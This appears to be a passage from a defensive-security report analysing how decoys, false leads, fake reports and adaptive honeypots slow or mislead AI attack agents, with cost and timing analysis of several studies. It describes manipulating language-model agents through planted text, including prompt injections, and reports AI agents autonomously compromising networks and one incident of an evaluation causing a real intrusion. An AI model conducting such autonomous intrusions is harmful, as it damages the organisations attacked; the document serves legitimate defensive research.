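| Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Spending per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |
| Astra: length of a run | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Astra: spending per run | $5.55 | $21.77 |
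| Astra: objectives per run | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports a cut in attack success of up to 91 percent and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. The 91 percent is the fall in the average number of objectives per run, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that succeeded fell less, from 99 percent to 19 percent. Despite the phrase "up to", 91 percent is not an upper limit, because GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek went from 39 successful runs out of 40 to none.

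Astra held up far better than the others, still reaching an objective in eight of its ten runs, compared with three for Opus and two for GLM. The average of 0.23 objectives per run over 70 runs comes to 16 in total, and Astra, with an average of 1.1, reached 11 of them. The combined result therefore depends heavily on which models Tracebit chose. A defender facing Astra would have seen a much weaker effect than the combined figure of 91 percent.

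The ranking of models may not carry over to other harnesses either. In Tracebit's November runs with ARTEX, GPT-6 Astra was the least successful model and GLM-5.3 the most. The change of harness probably explains the different ranking, but with only ten runs per model, luck could easily have affected it too.

Staged encryption used against GLM gives the clearest evidence that a false lead can waste time. GLM took 4.0 minutes on average to reach its first objective in the baseline and 31.2 minutes with the encrypted files, 7.8 times as long. It reached an objective in all ten runs under both conditions.

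### 825 pages from six fragments

An agent can keep following a false lead even after seeing through it. In one run described in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a decoy service gave GLM page after page of records. GLM recognised that the supply was effectively endless but still went through 825 pages, all built from the same six fragments.

Very few of those pages can have contained new information. If each page had contained one of the six fragments, chosen at random, GLM would have seen them all after about 15 pages on average, and the other 810 would have been repeats.

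The models that named traps in Honeyquest and attacked them anyway lost nothing by doing so. GLM kept going even though it was in a live run with a two-hour limit. In a run against a technique called HTTP parser pressure, it wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." It may have treated the trap's endlessness as an obstacle to get past instead of a reason to leave.

This is still a single run, and Tracebit presumably picked it because it was striking. The number of pages is also a poor guide to the cost. If the model had read each page in a separate turn, at 1,000 tokens a page and with nothing cut from the record, the formula for re-read text would give about 340 million tokens, which no harness would allow. An agent can also write a short script that downloads hundreds of pages and shows the model only the lines that differ, which takes some time but costs almost no money.

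### Cost per objective

To compare defences, it helps to have one number that reflects both wasted spending and lost success. Tracebit uses the cost per objective, which is total spending on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of objectives reached. If an agent spends *m* dollars per run and reaches *k* objectives per run on average, its cost per objective is

*C* = *m*/*k*

Now suppose that deception multiplies spending by *a* and objectives by *b*. The new cost is

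*C*′ = *am*/*bk* = (*a*/*b*)*C*

so the cost per objective rises by a factor of *a*/*b*. An agent that spends $5 and reaches two objectives per run pays $2.50 for each. If deception raises its spending to $20 and cuts its objectives to 0.5 per run, *a* is 4, *b* is one quarter, and the cost is $40, a 16-fold rise.

For Astra, *a* is 3.9 and *b* is 0.46. Its cost per objective rose 8.6-fold, from $2.31 to $19.79, compared with a 23-fold rise for the group.

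The 23-fold figure covers six models, because Tracebit had incomplete cost records for two of GPT-5.6 Cyber's runs. These six models reached all 16 of the objectives reached in the combined test. At $31.10 per objective, they spent about $498 over 60 runs, or $8.30 per run. In the baseline they spent around $3.30 per run, assuming they reached objectives at about the same rate as all seven models. Spending per run therefore rose about two and a half times, while the number of objectives reached fell to about a ninth. Most of the 23-fold rise comes from agents failing, and only a small part from their spending more.

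A defence can raise the cost per objective without wasting any of the attacker's money. If a false document persuades most agents to give up early, they might spend half as much and reach a twentieth as many objectives, which would raise the cost per objective tenfold. The fake penetration-test report was one of the nine techniques and turned some agents away from real targets, so the combined figure doesn't isolate the effect of the time-wasting leads.

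The measure is also undefined for a model that reaches no objective, as with Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek in the combined test, and pooling the models hides this. It becomes unstable when successes are rare. Even if the 16 objectives were independent events, chance alone could easily have produced as few as 9 or as many as 26. With the same spending, the cost per objective would range from about $19 to $55, or 14 to 42 times the baseline.

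Some attackers also need only one success, such as a thief who wants a single database. For them, the measure based on all objectives overstates the effect of the deception. Astra's cost per successful run rose from $5.55 to about $27, a factor of 4.9.

### What the timing figures leave out

Tracebit's average time to the first objective includes only the runs that reached one, so a defence that stops slow runs can make attackers look faster. If ten baseline runs all succeed, two in 4 minutes and eight in 20, the average is 16.8 minutes. If a false lead then stops all eight slow runs and doesn't affect the fast ones, the average falls to 4 minutes, even though the defence has prevented 80 percent of the attacks.

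Tracebit warns that its averages leave out failed runs. GPT-5.6 Cyber failed in six of its ten runs against HTTP parser pressure, so its average for that technique comes from only four runs. The comparison for GLM and staged encryption is not affected because every run succeeded.

A safer approach is to measure the share of all runs that had reached an objective by a given time, as in Tracebit's five-minute comparison. Another is to count every failed run as lasting the full two hours. By that measure, agents in the combined test went an average of at least 98 minutes without reaching an objective, however quickly the 13 successful runs finished.

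Total running time overstates the waste because it includes useful investigation as well as work on decoys, and any time after an agent has reached an objective. So not all of Astra's 81 minutes were wasted, and some may have been spent looking for more after it had already succeeded.

The rule for ending a run can also increase the difference. In Tracebit's usual procedure, a run ends when the agent has compromised the environment, gives up or runs out of time. An agent that succeeds quickly produces a short run, while one that keeps failing can go on for two hours. Anything that prevents success will therefore tend to lengthen the runs, even if no agent opens a time-wasting file. False data can also shorten a run, when an agent believes a false warning and stops early.

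With all nine techniques, Astra's runs were nine times as long as in the baseline but only four times as expensive, so its spending fell from about 62 cents a minute to about 27. This drop is what one would expect if the agent spent much of the extra time waiting for slow replies or for a cracking program to finish, although discounts on repeated text could also explain some of it.

A run that achieves no objective within the two-hour limit counts as a failure, but an attacker could let the same agent continue for another two hours. Some of the 57 failed runs might have succeeded with more time. A longer limit would increase both spending and the number of objectives achieved, and these results don't show which would rise faster.

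### Would a larger bill deter anyone?

The increase from $1.33 to $31.10 is about 23-fold, but $31.10 is still a trivial sum. Applying that ratio to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests what it might mean in a harder attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168.

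*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs by the model. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real attack on a similar network could cost more.

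The following figures are an illustration that combines two different settings. Nobody has tested Tracebit's techniques in AISI's range.

| Increase taken from Tracebit's experiment | Resulting cost of AISI's attack |
|---|---|
| 4.9 times (Astra, per successful run) | about $820 |
| 8.6 times (Astra, per objective) | about $1,440 |
| 23 times (six models, per objective) | about $3,900 |

The smallest increase is probably the best match, because AISI's test had a single goal and used a closely related model. But even $3,900 would not deter an attacker who expects to make $50,000 from a company's data, and it would be negligible to a government that wants a rival's secrets.

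A higher bill could deter attackers whose profits are small. In October 2025, Anthropic tested AI attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known weaknesses and found two new weaknesses. The exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation, and the model's bill was $3,476. A bill a little over 6 percent higher would have eliminated the profit.

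CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* calculates an average cost of $1.22 per contract searched and an average profit of about $109 per exploit. At that cost, searching about 180 more worthless contracts would have used up the entire $218 gain. The article adds that a real attacker would spend less by first filtering the contracts by value, age and audit history. False leads would then have to pass the filter to cost the attacker anything.

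The economic case is therefore strongest against attackers who try thousands of low-value targets and need each attempt to be cheap, and weak against someone who has picked one valuable company. Tracebit largely accepts this, writing that some attackers have plenty of time and money and that the real value of deception is in keeping them from their goal altogether.

### Cheaper models

Falling attack costs can also cancel out the increase caused by false leads. CryptoSlate reports that the number of tokens per successful smart-contract exploit fell by more than 70 percent in six months. If the cost of attacks on company networks fell at the same rate, and false leads remained just as effective, an attacker facing a 23-fold increase would be paying the original price again in about 16 months. For an 8.6-fold increase, it would take about 11 months. These estimates are rough because the decline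 for smart contracts may not apply to networks or continue for another year.

Attackers can also switch to a cheaper model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI analysis in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether they would match the more recent jumps in capability.

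An attacker's best choice of model depends on how well it handles deception as well as on its price. In Tracebit's October experiment, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in 30 runs against all nine techniques, so a lower price per token would only have reduced the money spent on failed runs. Astra spent the most per objective in the baseline of any model with published figures, but it was the most likely to succeed with all the traps in place. The ARTEX results weaken this point, because the same three model families reached an objective in 5 of 30 runs there.

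Lower prices also make it cheaper to check whether a lead is genuine. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses this with an economic model of fake credentials. A defender who wants an intruder to use a fake key will try to leave the intruder just willing to take the risk, but that is also when the intruder gains most from checking first. Under some conditions in the model, cheaper checks lead intruders to trigger fewer decoys without changing the number of attacks on real resources. A defender who sees fewer alerts could then wrongly conclude that fewer attackers are getting through. The paper studies the decision to use a credential rather than to abandon a long task, but a long task gives an agent many chances to check.

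### Many copies at once

An attacker can respond to delay by running several agents in parallel. If each copy succeeds with probability *s*, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

Opus reached an objective in three of ten runs against all nine techniques. Five independent copies with that success rate would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. They would cost five times as much as one copy, so the expected cost per objective would stay the same. The attacker would gain speed, because the copies would run at the same time rather than one after another.

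Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because they read the same files and tend to reason in similar ways. A lead that fools one will often fool the others. If a model is certain to fall for a trap, fifty copies are no better than one. An attacker can reduce this problem by mixing models, giving the agents different instructions, or having one agent warn the rest when it reaches a dead end. A warning also keeps the other agents from wasting time and money on the same false lead.

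Many attempts can also make an intrusion harder to follow. In July 2026, an automated evaluation of AI agents led to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Gans, an average of almost three a minute. Tracebit notes that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. It also quotes a prediction from an OpenAI talk that attackers will begin deploying collectives of agents on purpose. A false lead that draws hundreds more attempts could add to this noise, unless the defender marks traffic to the decoy so that responders can set it aside.

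If parallel agents all work through the same stolen account, an alert from any one of them can lead the defender to disable that account, which stops them all at once. An attacker can avoid this by using a separate account for each agent, but then has to obtain those accounts.

### What a delay is worth

A delay helps the defender only if someone, or some program, uses it. If an alert arrives at time *t* and the response takes *R* minutes, the defender can prevent an objective that the agent would otherwise reach at time *T* only when

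*t* + *R* < *T*

Suppose a canary raises an alert after three minutes and the defender needs ten more to disable the stolen identity, so the response is complete at 13 minutes. An agent that reaches its objective after 4.0 minutes, GLM's baseline average, finishes nine minutes before that. If staged encryption keeps it busy until 31.2 minutes, the defender has 18 minutes to spare. A response that takes an hour is too late in both cases, and the encryption only increases the attacker's bill.

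Three minutes is a realistic time for the alert. In the ARTEX test, Tracebit found that most runs touched a canary within five minutes. Response times vary far more. An automated rule can disable an identity in seconds, but a small company may not look at its alerts until the next morning. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Tracebit that delays give his firm's defensive agents more chances to act first.

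Tracebit's experiment measured the delay but not whether it helps defenders stop an attack, because nobody responded to the alerts. AISI's ranges have also lacked active defenders. Whether the extra minutes are enough to stop an attack can therefore only be inferred from the timing, and the average time can mislead because a few very long runs can raise it while most attacks still finish before the response. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to disable the agent's identity at a fixed interval after each alert, with and without the false leads, and count the objectives the agent had reached by then.

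## False statements that turn agents away from real targets

Besides planting false leads for an agent to pursue, a defender can plant false statements that give it a reason to leave a real target alone. Examples include a log entry about a security update that never happened, a version number with no known flaws, and a report that describes a valuable database as a trap. An agent that accepts the statement moves on without attacking, but one that attacks anyway will discover that the statement is false.

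### Wrong facts in an automated planner

An early test of this idea used attack programs that contained no language model. In *Mirage*, Kouremetis, Alford and Lawrence (2023) ran 72 trial attacks on a small Windows network using Caldera, a program from the US research organisation MITRE that imitates attackers. Caldera records facts as it goes, such as a stolen password or the location of a file, and a planner uses them to choose the next action.

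The researchers compared three planners. The simplest carried out every action available at each step. A "look-ahead" planner chose the action with the highest expected reward over the next several steps, and a "guided" planner mapped the possible attacks and followed the shortest path to its goal. Each planner ran two kinds of attack. One collected files and sent them out, and the other was a copy of the BlackSun ransomware, which encrypts files. Both could spread to other machines.

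The three deceptions all involved files. Sneaky Files renamed the files in certain folders as soon as the attacker searched for them, so the old names no longer worked. Black Hole Directory emptied the folder where the attacker was collecting stolen files, and the attacker discovered the loss only when it tried to send them out. File Facade replaced stolen files with large files of random data to waste the attacker's time.

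All three deceptions made the planners perform worse. In the theft attacks, the two advanced planners were faster than the simple one, but the deceptions made many more of their actions fail. File Facade also gave them more information to consider, which greatly increased their planning time. Black Hole Directory stopped the ransomware from spreading to any other machine. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

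The attacker would have found the collection folder empty if it had listed the contents once. Caldera's planners did not prompt this check because they do not account for how reliable a recorded fact is. The team later trained an agent that learned by trial and error on a simulated network. Black Hole Directory took away most of this agent's reward, but the agent learned to abandon that line of attack, and its attacks became shorter. An agent can therefore learn to stop relying on a belief that keeps failing, even without reading anything.

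### How a false statement reaches an agent's notes

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn and colleagues studied how false statements get into the notes of three attack agents, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, even though a language model can treat a statement as suspect as soon as it reads it. Each agent uses a language model first to summarise a tool's output, then to add the summary to its running notes and pick the next task, and finally to write the command for that task.

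The notes can outlast the text they came from. PentestGPT, for example, kept only the last five commands in its chat history. If the notes read "server fully patched" but don't record that this came from a comment in a web page, the model can't evaluate the source at later steps. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that models retained a planted fact and took it into account in all later steps, even when it appeared somewhere odd, such as a security log inside a web page.

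The simplest false statement in the study was that the host had no known flaws. When a log contained a line about an update that had fixed all known flaws, the model abandoned the ones it had planned to test. Sometimes a bare statement that the host had no vulnerabilities was enough to make the agent report that it had found none.

Agents tend to look for flaws known to exist in a particular software version, so a false version number can send them after flaws that the target doesn't have. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found this especially common with notorious versions. For instance, the text "OpenSSL 1.0.1" led agents to try Heartbleed, a famous flaw in that encryption software. The researchers suggest putting false version numbers in fake logs and settings files to avoid confusing legitimate users.

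A defender can also hide a real lead among false ones. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a task list with one obviously valuable entry, a login with verified credentials, and then added worthless tasks based on fake flaws, ports and software versions. After about 60 of these, the agent's accuracy in choosing the right task fell from 100 percent to around 20 percent, even though the full list, including the login, still fitted in the context window.

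An agent's search order can have a similar effect. In another test, the researchers put 250 nested folders with enticing names like "private_docs" on a file server. In 20 trials, PentestGPT consistently followed them to the bottom before looking elsewhere.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* lists 15 techniques and classifies 11 as misinformation, but not all 11 are false data as this report uses the term. One is a fake notice from the IT department that leads the agent to download the defender's code and run it on the attacker's machine, which is a counterattack. Another uses control characters so that the model reads a garbled version number while people see the correct one. The four techniques outside the misinformation category include a prompt injection, text that triggers safety refusals, and rare character sequences that make some models produce nonsense.

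Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also wrapped their false statements in prompt injections. This made the all-clears more effective but weakened most of the other techniques, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation.

### Perfect protection on eleven machines

In the first of two main tests, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues inserted 249 pieces of text into each of 17 kinds of material that an agent might read, such as command histories and web pages. They showed the altered material to the three agents, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The average success rate ranged from 55 to 68 percent across the models.

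A second language model judged whether the misinformation succeeded. In general, it counted as a success if it got into the agent's notes, so an agent could write down a false statement, ignore it and still count as deceived. The example given for an all-clear is stricter and requires the agent to stop.

The second test ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines built for hacking competitions. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with it. For the defended runs, the researchers planted ten items on each machine, drawn at random from the combinations of technique and location that worked best in the first test.

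| Stage reached in at least one run | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Found a way in | 8 of 11 machines | 0 of 11 |
| Used it to get in | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Completed every stage, up to full control | 5 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The reported 100 percent protection therefore includes three machines on which the agent found no way in even without the defence, and six on which it never completed every stage. The effect is still large. The agent found a way in on 19 of 33 attempts without the defence and on none with it.

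The ten items were a mixture, so the result doesn't show what false claims that the machine was safe would achieve alone. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues attribute much of the effect to fake flaws, credentials and web directories, which filled the agent's notes with worthless tasks. This suggests that these fakes did more than the claims of safety.

### Thirteen planted items and newer models

A year later, the same kind of text had almost no effect. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 items, adapted mostly from *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, as a comparison for its adaptive decoy system. It moved the text into page comments and other output that an agent attacking a website would read.

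They measured the effect with a score called Interference@20:

Interference@20 = (steps affected by planted items) / 20

Across six models and six types of deception, agents spent on average less than 20% of their steps on false clues.

Records of the agents' actions suggest an even smaller effect. The researchers could not attribute any action to eight of the 13 items, and each of the other five led to only one or two actions before the agent returned to its attack. If the items had these same effects in 20-step runs, the average score would be at most 0.04.

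Wang and colleagues found three reasons for the failures. Six items had nothing to do with what the agent was trying at the time, so the agent ignored them. Five offered a clue that the agent could disprove with one or two checks. One was a statement that an account named LLM had a weak password. The agent found no such name in the machine's list of accounts, so it dropped the idea instead of guessing thousands of passwords. The last two failed because the agent already had an exploit it knew worked.

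The 13 items didn't prevent any attacks either. The researchers tested four models on 15 web applications with real, critical flaws, giving each model three attempts at each application. At least one attempt succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, both without a defence and with all 13 items in place.

This test could have missed a modest effect, because a combination counted as a success if just one of three attempts succeeded. If the planted text had cut the success rate of each attempt from 90 to 70 percent, the chance of at least one success in every one of the 29 combinations would still have been about 45 percent. If it had halved the rate to 45 percent, that chance would have been under 1 percent. The planted text may therefore have had a small benefit, but it can't have come close to the total protection of 2025.

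### Why the two results differ

The two teams measured influence differently, but that explains only part of the contrast. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues could count a false statement as effective once it appeared in the agent's notes, while Wang and colleagues looked for a change in what the agent did. If an agent wrote down a false version number and then attacked as planned, the first study could count that as a success and the second as no effect.

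Counting actions also measures the effect of bait better than that of a false all-clear. An agent that believes a server is patched skips an attack it would otherwise have made, which leaves no action to count. Wang and colleagues recorded no action attributable to the false all-clear, but they would have recorded none whether it worked perfectly or not at all. The number of successful attacks is a fairer test, and the two studies still disagree sharply on it.

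The difference in models is a more likely explanation. The 2025 attacks used GPT-4o, which failed to find a way into three machines even without a defence. The later study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. A model that can test a flaw directly has less need to rely on a log entry about it. However, GPT-5.4 exploited only three of the 15 applications and MiniMax M3 only two, and the planted text did not lower either number. These counts are small, but they are a reason to doubt that only the most successful attackers can ignore false statements.

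The program around the model had changed too. Wang and colleagues used a newer version of PentestGPT that runs its own tools, whereas the original relied on a person to run each command and paste in the result. An agent that can run its own checks is better able to resist false statements that are easy to disprove.

The tasks also differed. A practice machine can have many services and files to search, and false entries can easily crowd the agent's list of things to try. An agent attacking a single web application has a narrower search and can more easily dismiss text about an unrelated service. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also chose from their best-performing combinations, while Wang and colleagues adapted the ideas to a setting for which nobody had tuned them. Wang and colleagues were promoting an adaptive alternative, so they had little incentive to make the fixed items as strong as possible.

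Because all of these changed at once, the two studies can't show how much each mattered. The 2026 result is the better guide for a defender facing current agents, at least for short notices in web pages.

### Real targets labelled as canaries

A longer document with a more alarming message did much better against some models. It was a fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries, one of nine techniques in Tracebit's October 2026 experiment. Tracebit tested it in the same environment and with the same time limit as the time-wasting techniques.

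With the report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 without it. For these four models, the report had almost the same effect as all nine techniques combined. According to Tracebit, some agents treated the warnings as true and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

The result fits Tracebit's earlier test, in which a warning in the prompt cut the agents' success. Tracebit noted then that defenders don't write the attacker's prompt. However, a false report gives the agent a similar warning in a file it chooses to read.

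Astra, by contrast, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it, probably because the report identified the real targets. An agent that doubts the labels, or tests one and finds it false, has a list of valuable resources that it would otherwise have had to find itself. With only about ten runs per model, the speed-up could be partly luck, but a false warning that fails to deter an agent may help it instead.

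This creates a problem for a defender who doesn't know which model the attacker is using. To protect a particular database, the report has to describe the database clearly enough for the agent to recognise, and that description helps an agent that doesn't believe the report to find it. A log entry stored on the target itself reveals much less, since an agent reading it has already found the target.

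### Why a warning can work better than an all-clear

An agent has a much better reason to avoid a server if it believes the server is a canary than if it believes the server is patched, as a simple calculation shows. It expects an attack on a canary to give it away, but an attack on a patched server only to fail.

Let *p* be the probability that a target is open to attack, *v* the value of a successful attack and *c* the price of one attempt. If a failed attempt has no other consequences, the same rule applies as for reading one more page of a possibly false archive:

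*pv* > *c*

With *v* at $100 and *c* at five cents, the agent should try whenever *p* is above 0.05 percent. Suppose an agent starts with even odds and reads a notice that appears 50 times as often on patched servers as on vulnerable ones. The notice is strong evidence, but it only lowers *p* to about 2 percent, so a five-cent attempt still has an expected gain of about $2.

A possible trap adds a loss *L*, for example because the defender disables the stolen account. If the target is either a real opening or a canary, the attempt is worthwhile only when

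*pv* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*

If the loss is also $100, *p* has to be above roughly 50 percent. A warning can protect the target just by making the agent unsure, while an all-clear has to make the agent almost certain.

Some models gave up after a plain all-clear in 2025, but the calculation shows what a careful attacker could train or instruct an agent to do. It also suggests all-clears should be most useful where attempts are risky for the attacker, for instance where an exploit might crash the service or a failed login might lock the account.

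Agents in Tracebit's test risked nothing by ignoring a label that called a real target a canary, because touching a real target raises no canary alert and nobody responded to alerts anyway. Ignoring such labels would be riskier in a network where defenders cut off intruders who touch the genuine canaries.

### What makes a false statement believable

The clearest attempt at a theory is *HoneyContent* (Pappa and Roberts, 2026), a position paper by two deception practitioners. It draws on two theories of how people judge information to argue that defenders should surround a deception with a plausible story. It offers an illustrative scenario and anecdotal experience from industry, but reports no test. Much of its case for applying the ideas to AI agents rests on *Cloak, Honey, Trap* and a conversation with Mirsky, one of that paper's three authors.

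Pappa and Roberts first require that the invented part of the story match both the public record and the technical data. In one of their examples, a company has publicly announced that it is expanding its cloud services, and the defender adds invented network addresses for newly hired developers. An attacker can easily believe this because companies do add addresses for new developers when they expand.

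An active system is hard to hide because a false statement about it has to be compatible with all the other evidence an attack agent may find. A notice that a database was retired last year conflicts with this morning's backup, open connections from a web server and settings files that still point to the database. An agent may come across any of these during an ordinary search, and the defender can't remove most of them without disrupting the business. "This database is a canary" fits such evidence more easily than "this database is empty", because a good canary is supposed to look busy.

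The warning was also partly true in Tracebit's environment. Every run included ordinary canaries, so an agent that had already recognised one had evidence for the report's general message. This makes the false labels less surprising, but whether it affected the agents' decisions is uncertain.

The apparent source also matters. According to warranting theory, one of the two theories in *HoneyContent*, people trust information more when the person it describes seems to have less control over it. A company controls almost everything an intruder reads on its network, so the intruder has good reason to be suspicious. A penetration-test report at least appears to come from outside testers writing for the company's own staff. A comment in a public web page stating that the site has no flaws lacks this advantage, because the site's owner could have put it there for anyone to read.

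Agents don't always keep track of this difference. Pappa and Roberts report Mirsky's view that language-model agents generally can't judge whether content is authentic, and that their judgement depends on how a defender presents it. One reason is that when an agent's notes summarise a claim without its source, an official report and a stray comment can look the same. The failures that Wang and colleagues recorded suggest that this limitation isn't fixed, since agents can also compensate by testing the content itself.

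The second theory, signalling theory, is that people generally consider a signal reliable if anyone faking it would lose more than they could gain. A defender can write a line of text with almost no effort, so an attacker has little reason to trust the text on its own. A service that consistently behaves like the patched version is better evidence, but it takes more work to build.

For the defender, what may matter most is how hard a false statement is to check. It will mislead an agent for longer if the agent can't test it quickly or safely.

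| False statement | A check that could expose it | Cost or risk to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An account has a weak password | Look for its name in the list of accounts | Almost nothing, once inside the machine |
| A service runs an old version | Send a request that the old version answers differently | One request |
| An update fixed a known flaw | Try the exploit | One attempt, which the defender may notice |
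| A database is a canary | Look for programs and staff that use it | Several searches, with no certain answer |
| The same database is a canary | Connect to it | An alert, if the statement is true |

The canary label is unusually hard to check, because the most direct check is the action the agent has reason to avoid. Safer checks are slower and give ambiguous results, since a careful defender would give a canary convincing signs of use. This may be why the label worked so well on four models, although Tracebit didn't test that explanation.

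An attacker can make the direct check less risky by using an expendable stolen account. If the database is real, the attacker can also stop trusting every other label in the report. A single test can therefore discredit a false report that covers 20 targets, whereas the agent would have to test 20 unrelated statements one by one. Unrelated statements take more work to write, and each has to fit the facts about its own target.

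## Decoy environments that grow as the agent explores

A false statement in a file stops fooling an agent once the agent tests it, but a decoy machine can survive many more tests because it answers the agent's commands. An agent can spend most of an attack on such a machine. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an attack agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attacked ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three defences.

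| Defence | Runs that stole data | Commands spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoy machines | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Static decoy machines, passwords and files | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoy machines, with a reaction when the agent touches one | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The agent wasted about 90 percent of its commands, but it was also a weak attacker. It stole data in only two of the ten runs without decoys, and in none of the thirty with them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the runs without decoys about 6 percent of the time.

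No data was stolen in any defended run, so these results can't show whether a reactive defence beats a static one. Singer and colleagues made that comparison with attack scripts that used no language model. One test network imitated that of Equifax, the American credit agency that lost millions of people's records in 2017, and another imitated a fuel pipeline operator's. Static decoys usually delayed the scripts without stopping them. Decoy machines, passwords and files slowed an imitation of the Equifax intruders by 49 percent, but slowed an attacker that already knew the network by only 2.5 percent. That attacker touched the decoys only after taking all the data.

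The defences that reacted stopped many of the scripted attacks. When a machine contacted a decoy, the defence restored both to a clean copy, which removed the attacker's foothold. Singer and colleagues showed the value of responding to an alert, but their decoys never changed, so they did not test whether a decoy should adapt its content to the attacker. That question matters most when nobody is ready to respond.

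### How a fixed decoy runs out

A fixed decoy fails when the agent asks for something its designer did not prepare, because a single wrong reply may be enough for the agent to recognise the decoy. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot, imitates a Linux machine with a fixed set of files and scripted replies. In *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues ran thirteen ordinary reconnaissance commands on it. Several returned "command not found", including one that lists open ports. A request for the compiler's version returned a template with the number missing, and the port scanner crashed on first use.

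A fixed decoy can also become inconsistent over time. If a honeypot resets between visits, the tools and back doors that the attacker installed on an earlier visit will be gone.

A defender can have a language model write the replies so that the decoy has an answer to every command, but this makes contradictions more likely. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude from earlier work that the main failure of such decoys is lost state, not unconvincing prose. The model omits a file that the agent created, changes the current directory, or falls back on details common in its training data. Their own first prototype confused files with directories.

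Small error rates add up over a long attack. If each reply has a probability *e* of contradicting an earlier one, and the errors are independent, a session of *n* replies stays consistent with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 1 percent, only about 37 percent of 100-reply sessions would contain no contradiction. At 0.1 percent, about 90 percent would.

The usual remedy is to store the facts outside the model. In *HydraPoT*, Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues (2026) built a honeypot that divides commands among Cowrie, a small local model and a larger cloud model. They tested it on 29 pairs of commands in which the second command depended on a change made by the first, and a different component handled each command. The second reply matched that of a real Ubuntu machine in 15 to 79 percent of cases without a shared record, depending on the components, and in all cases with one. Two commands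 are an easy test of memory, though, since recorded attacks from the same source averaged about 20 commands.

### Building a decoy on request

AgentSnare, the adaptive system that Wang and colleagues compared with their 13 planted items, keeps a ledger of every fact established so far about the decoy environment, including changes the agent has made. A graph of plausible discoveries links each item to what it could lead to, such as a password to the service that accepts it. A small language model proposes new content. An ordinary program, the "virtual kernel", checks and stores each proposal and carries out the agent's commands.

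At step *t*, the model receives

*x*ₜ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *W*ₜ, *F*ₜ, *q*)

where *h*ₜ is the history of the session inside the decoy, *a*ₜ the agent's latest command, *W*ₜ the ledger, *F*ₜ the discoveries that the graph allows next, and *q* a fixed description of the real server. The model returns two things:

*c*ₜ = (*õ*ₜ, Δ*W*ₜ)

The first is a proposed reply, and the second is the set of new facts that must hold in the decoy for that reply to be true.

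A request for a settings file shows how the parts work together.

1. The agent examines a real web application. A program in front of the application has added hints to its pages and replies, which point to a maintenance login that needs no password. The agent logs in and reaches a command line inside the decoy.

2. The agent asks to read /src/app/.env, a kind of file in which web applications often keep their settings and passwords. The decoy has no such file yet. The graph allows this file to reveal settings and credentials, but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.

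3. The model proposes the file's text, which includes the address of an internal database and the name and password of an account. It also lists the supporting facts: this file exists, this database server exists, and this account has this password.

4. The kernel checks whether the reply fits the command, whether it agrees with the ledger, and whether the decoy could reproduce it later. It also looks for real secrets and for violations of basic rules, such as file permissions. If a check fails, the agent gets an error that adds no new facts. Otherwise, the kernel stores the facts and shows the file.

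5. The agent uses the account to connect to the database. Both are in the ledger, so the login can succeed. If the agent now asks for a list of tables, the model can invent some that suit the application, and the kernel checks and stores them too.

6. When the agent reads the file again or repeats a query, the kernel answers from the ledger without calling the model. The reply therefore agrees with the earlier one.

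Unlike an ordinary planted password, this one works, and the login leads to another task.

Content can pass every check and still fail to interest an attacker, so Wang and colleagues trained the model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote three possible replies, and a simulated attacker produced four possible next moves after each valid reply. The simulation kept the reply that most often led the attacker to stay in the decoy. Qwen3-4B learned from 24,807 of these choices. The training data included nothing from the applications in the final test.

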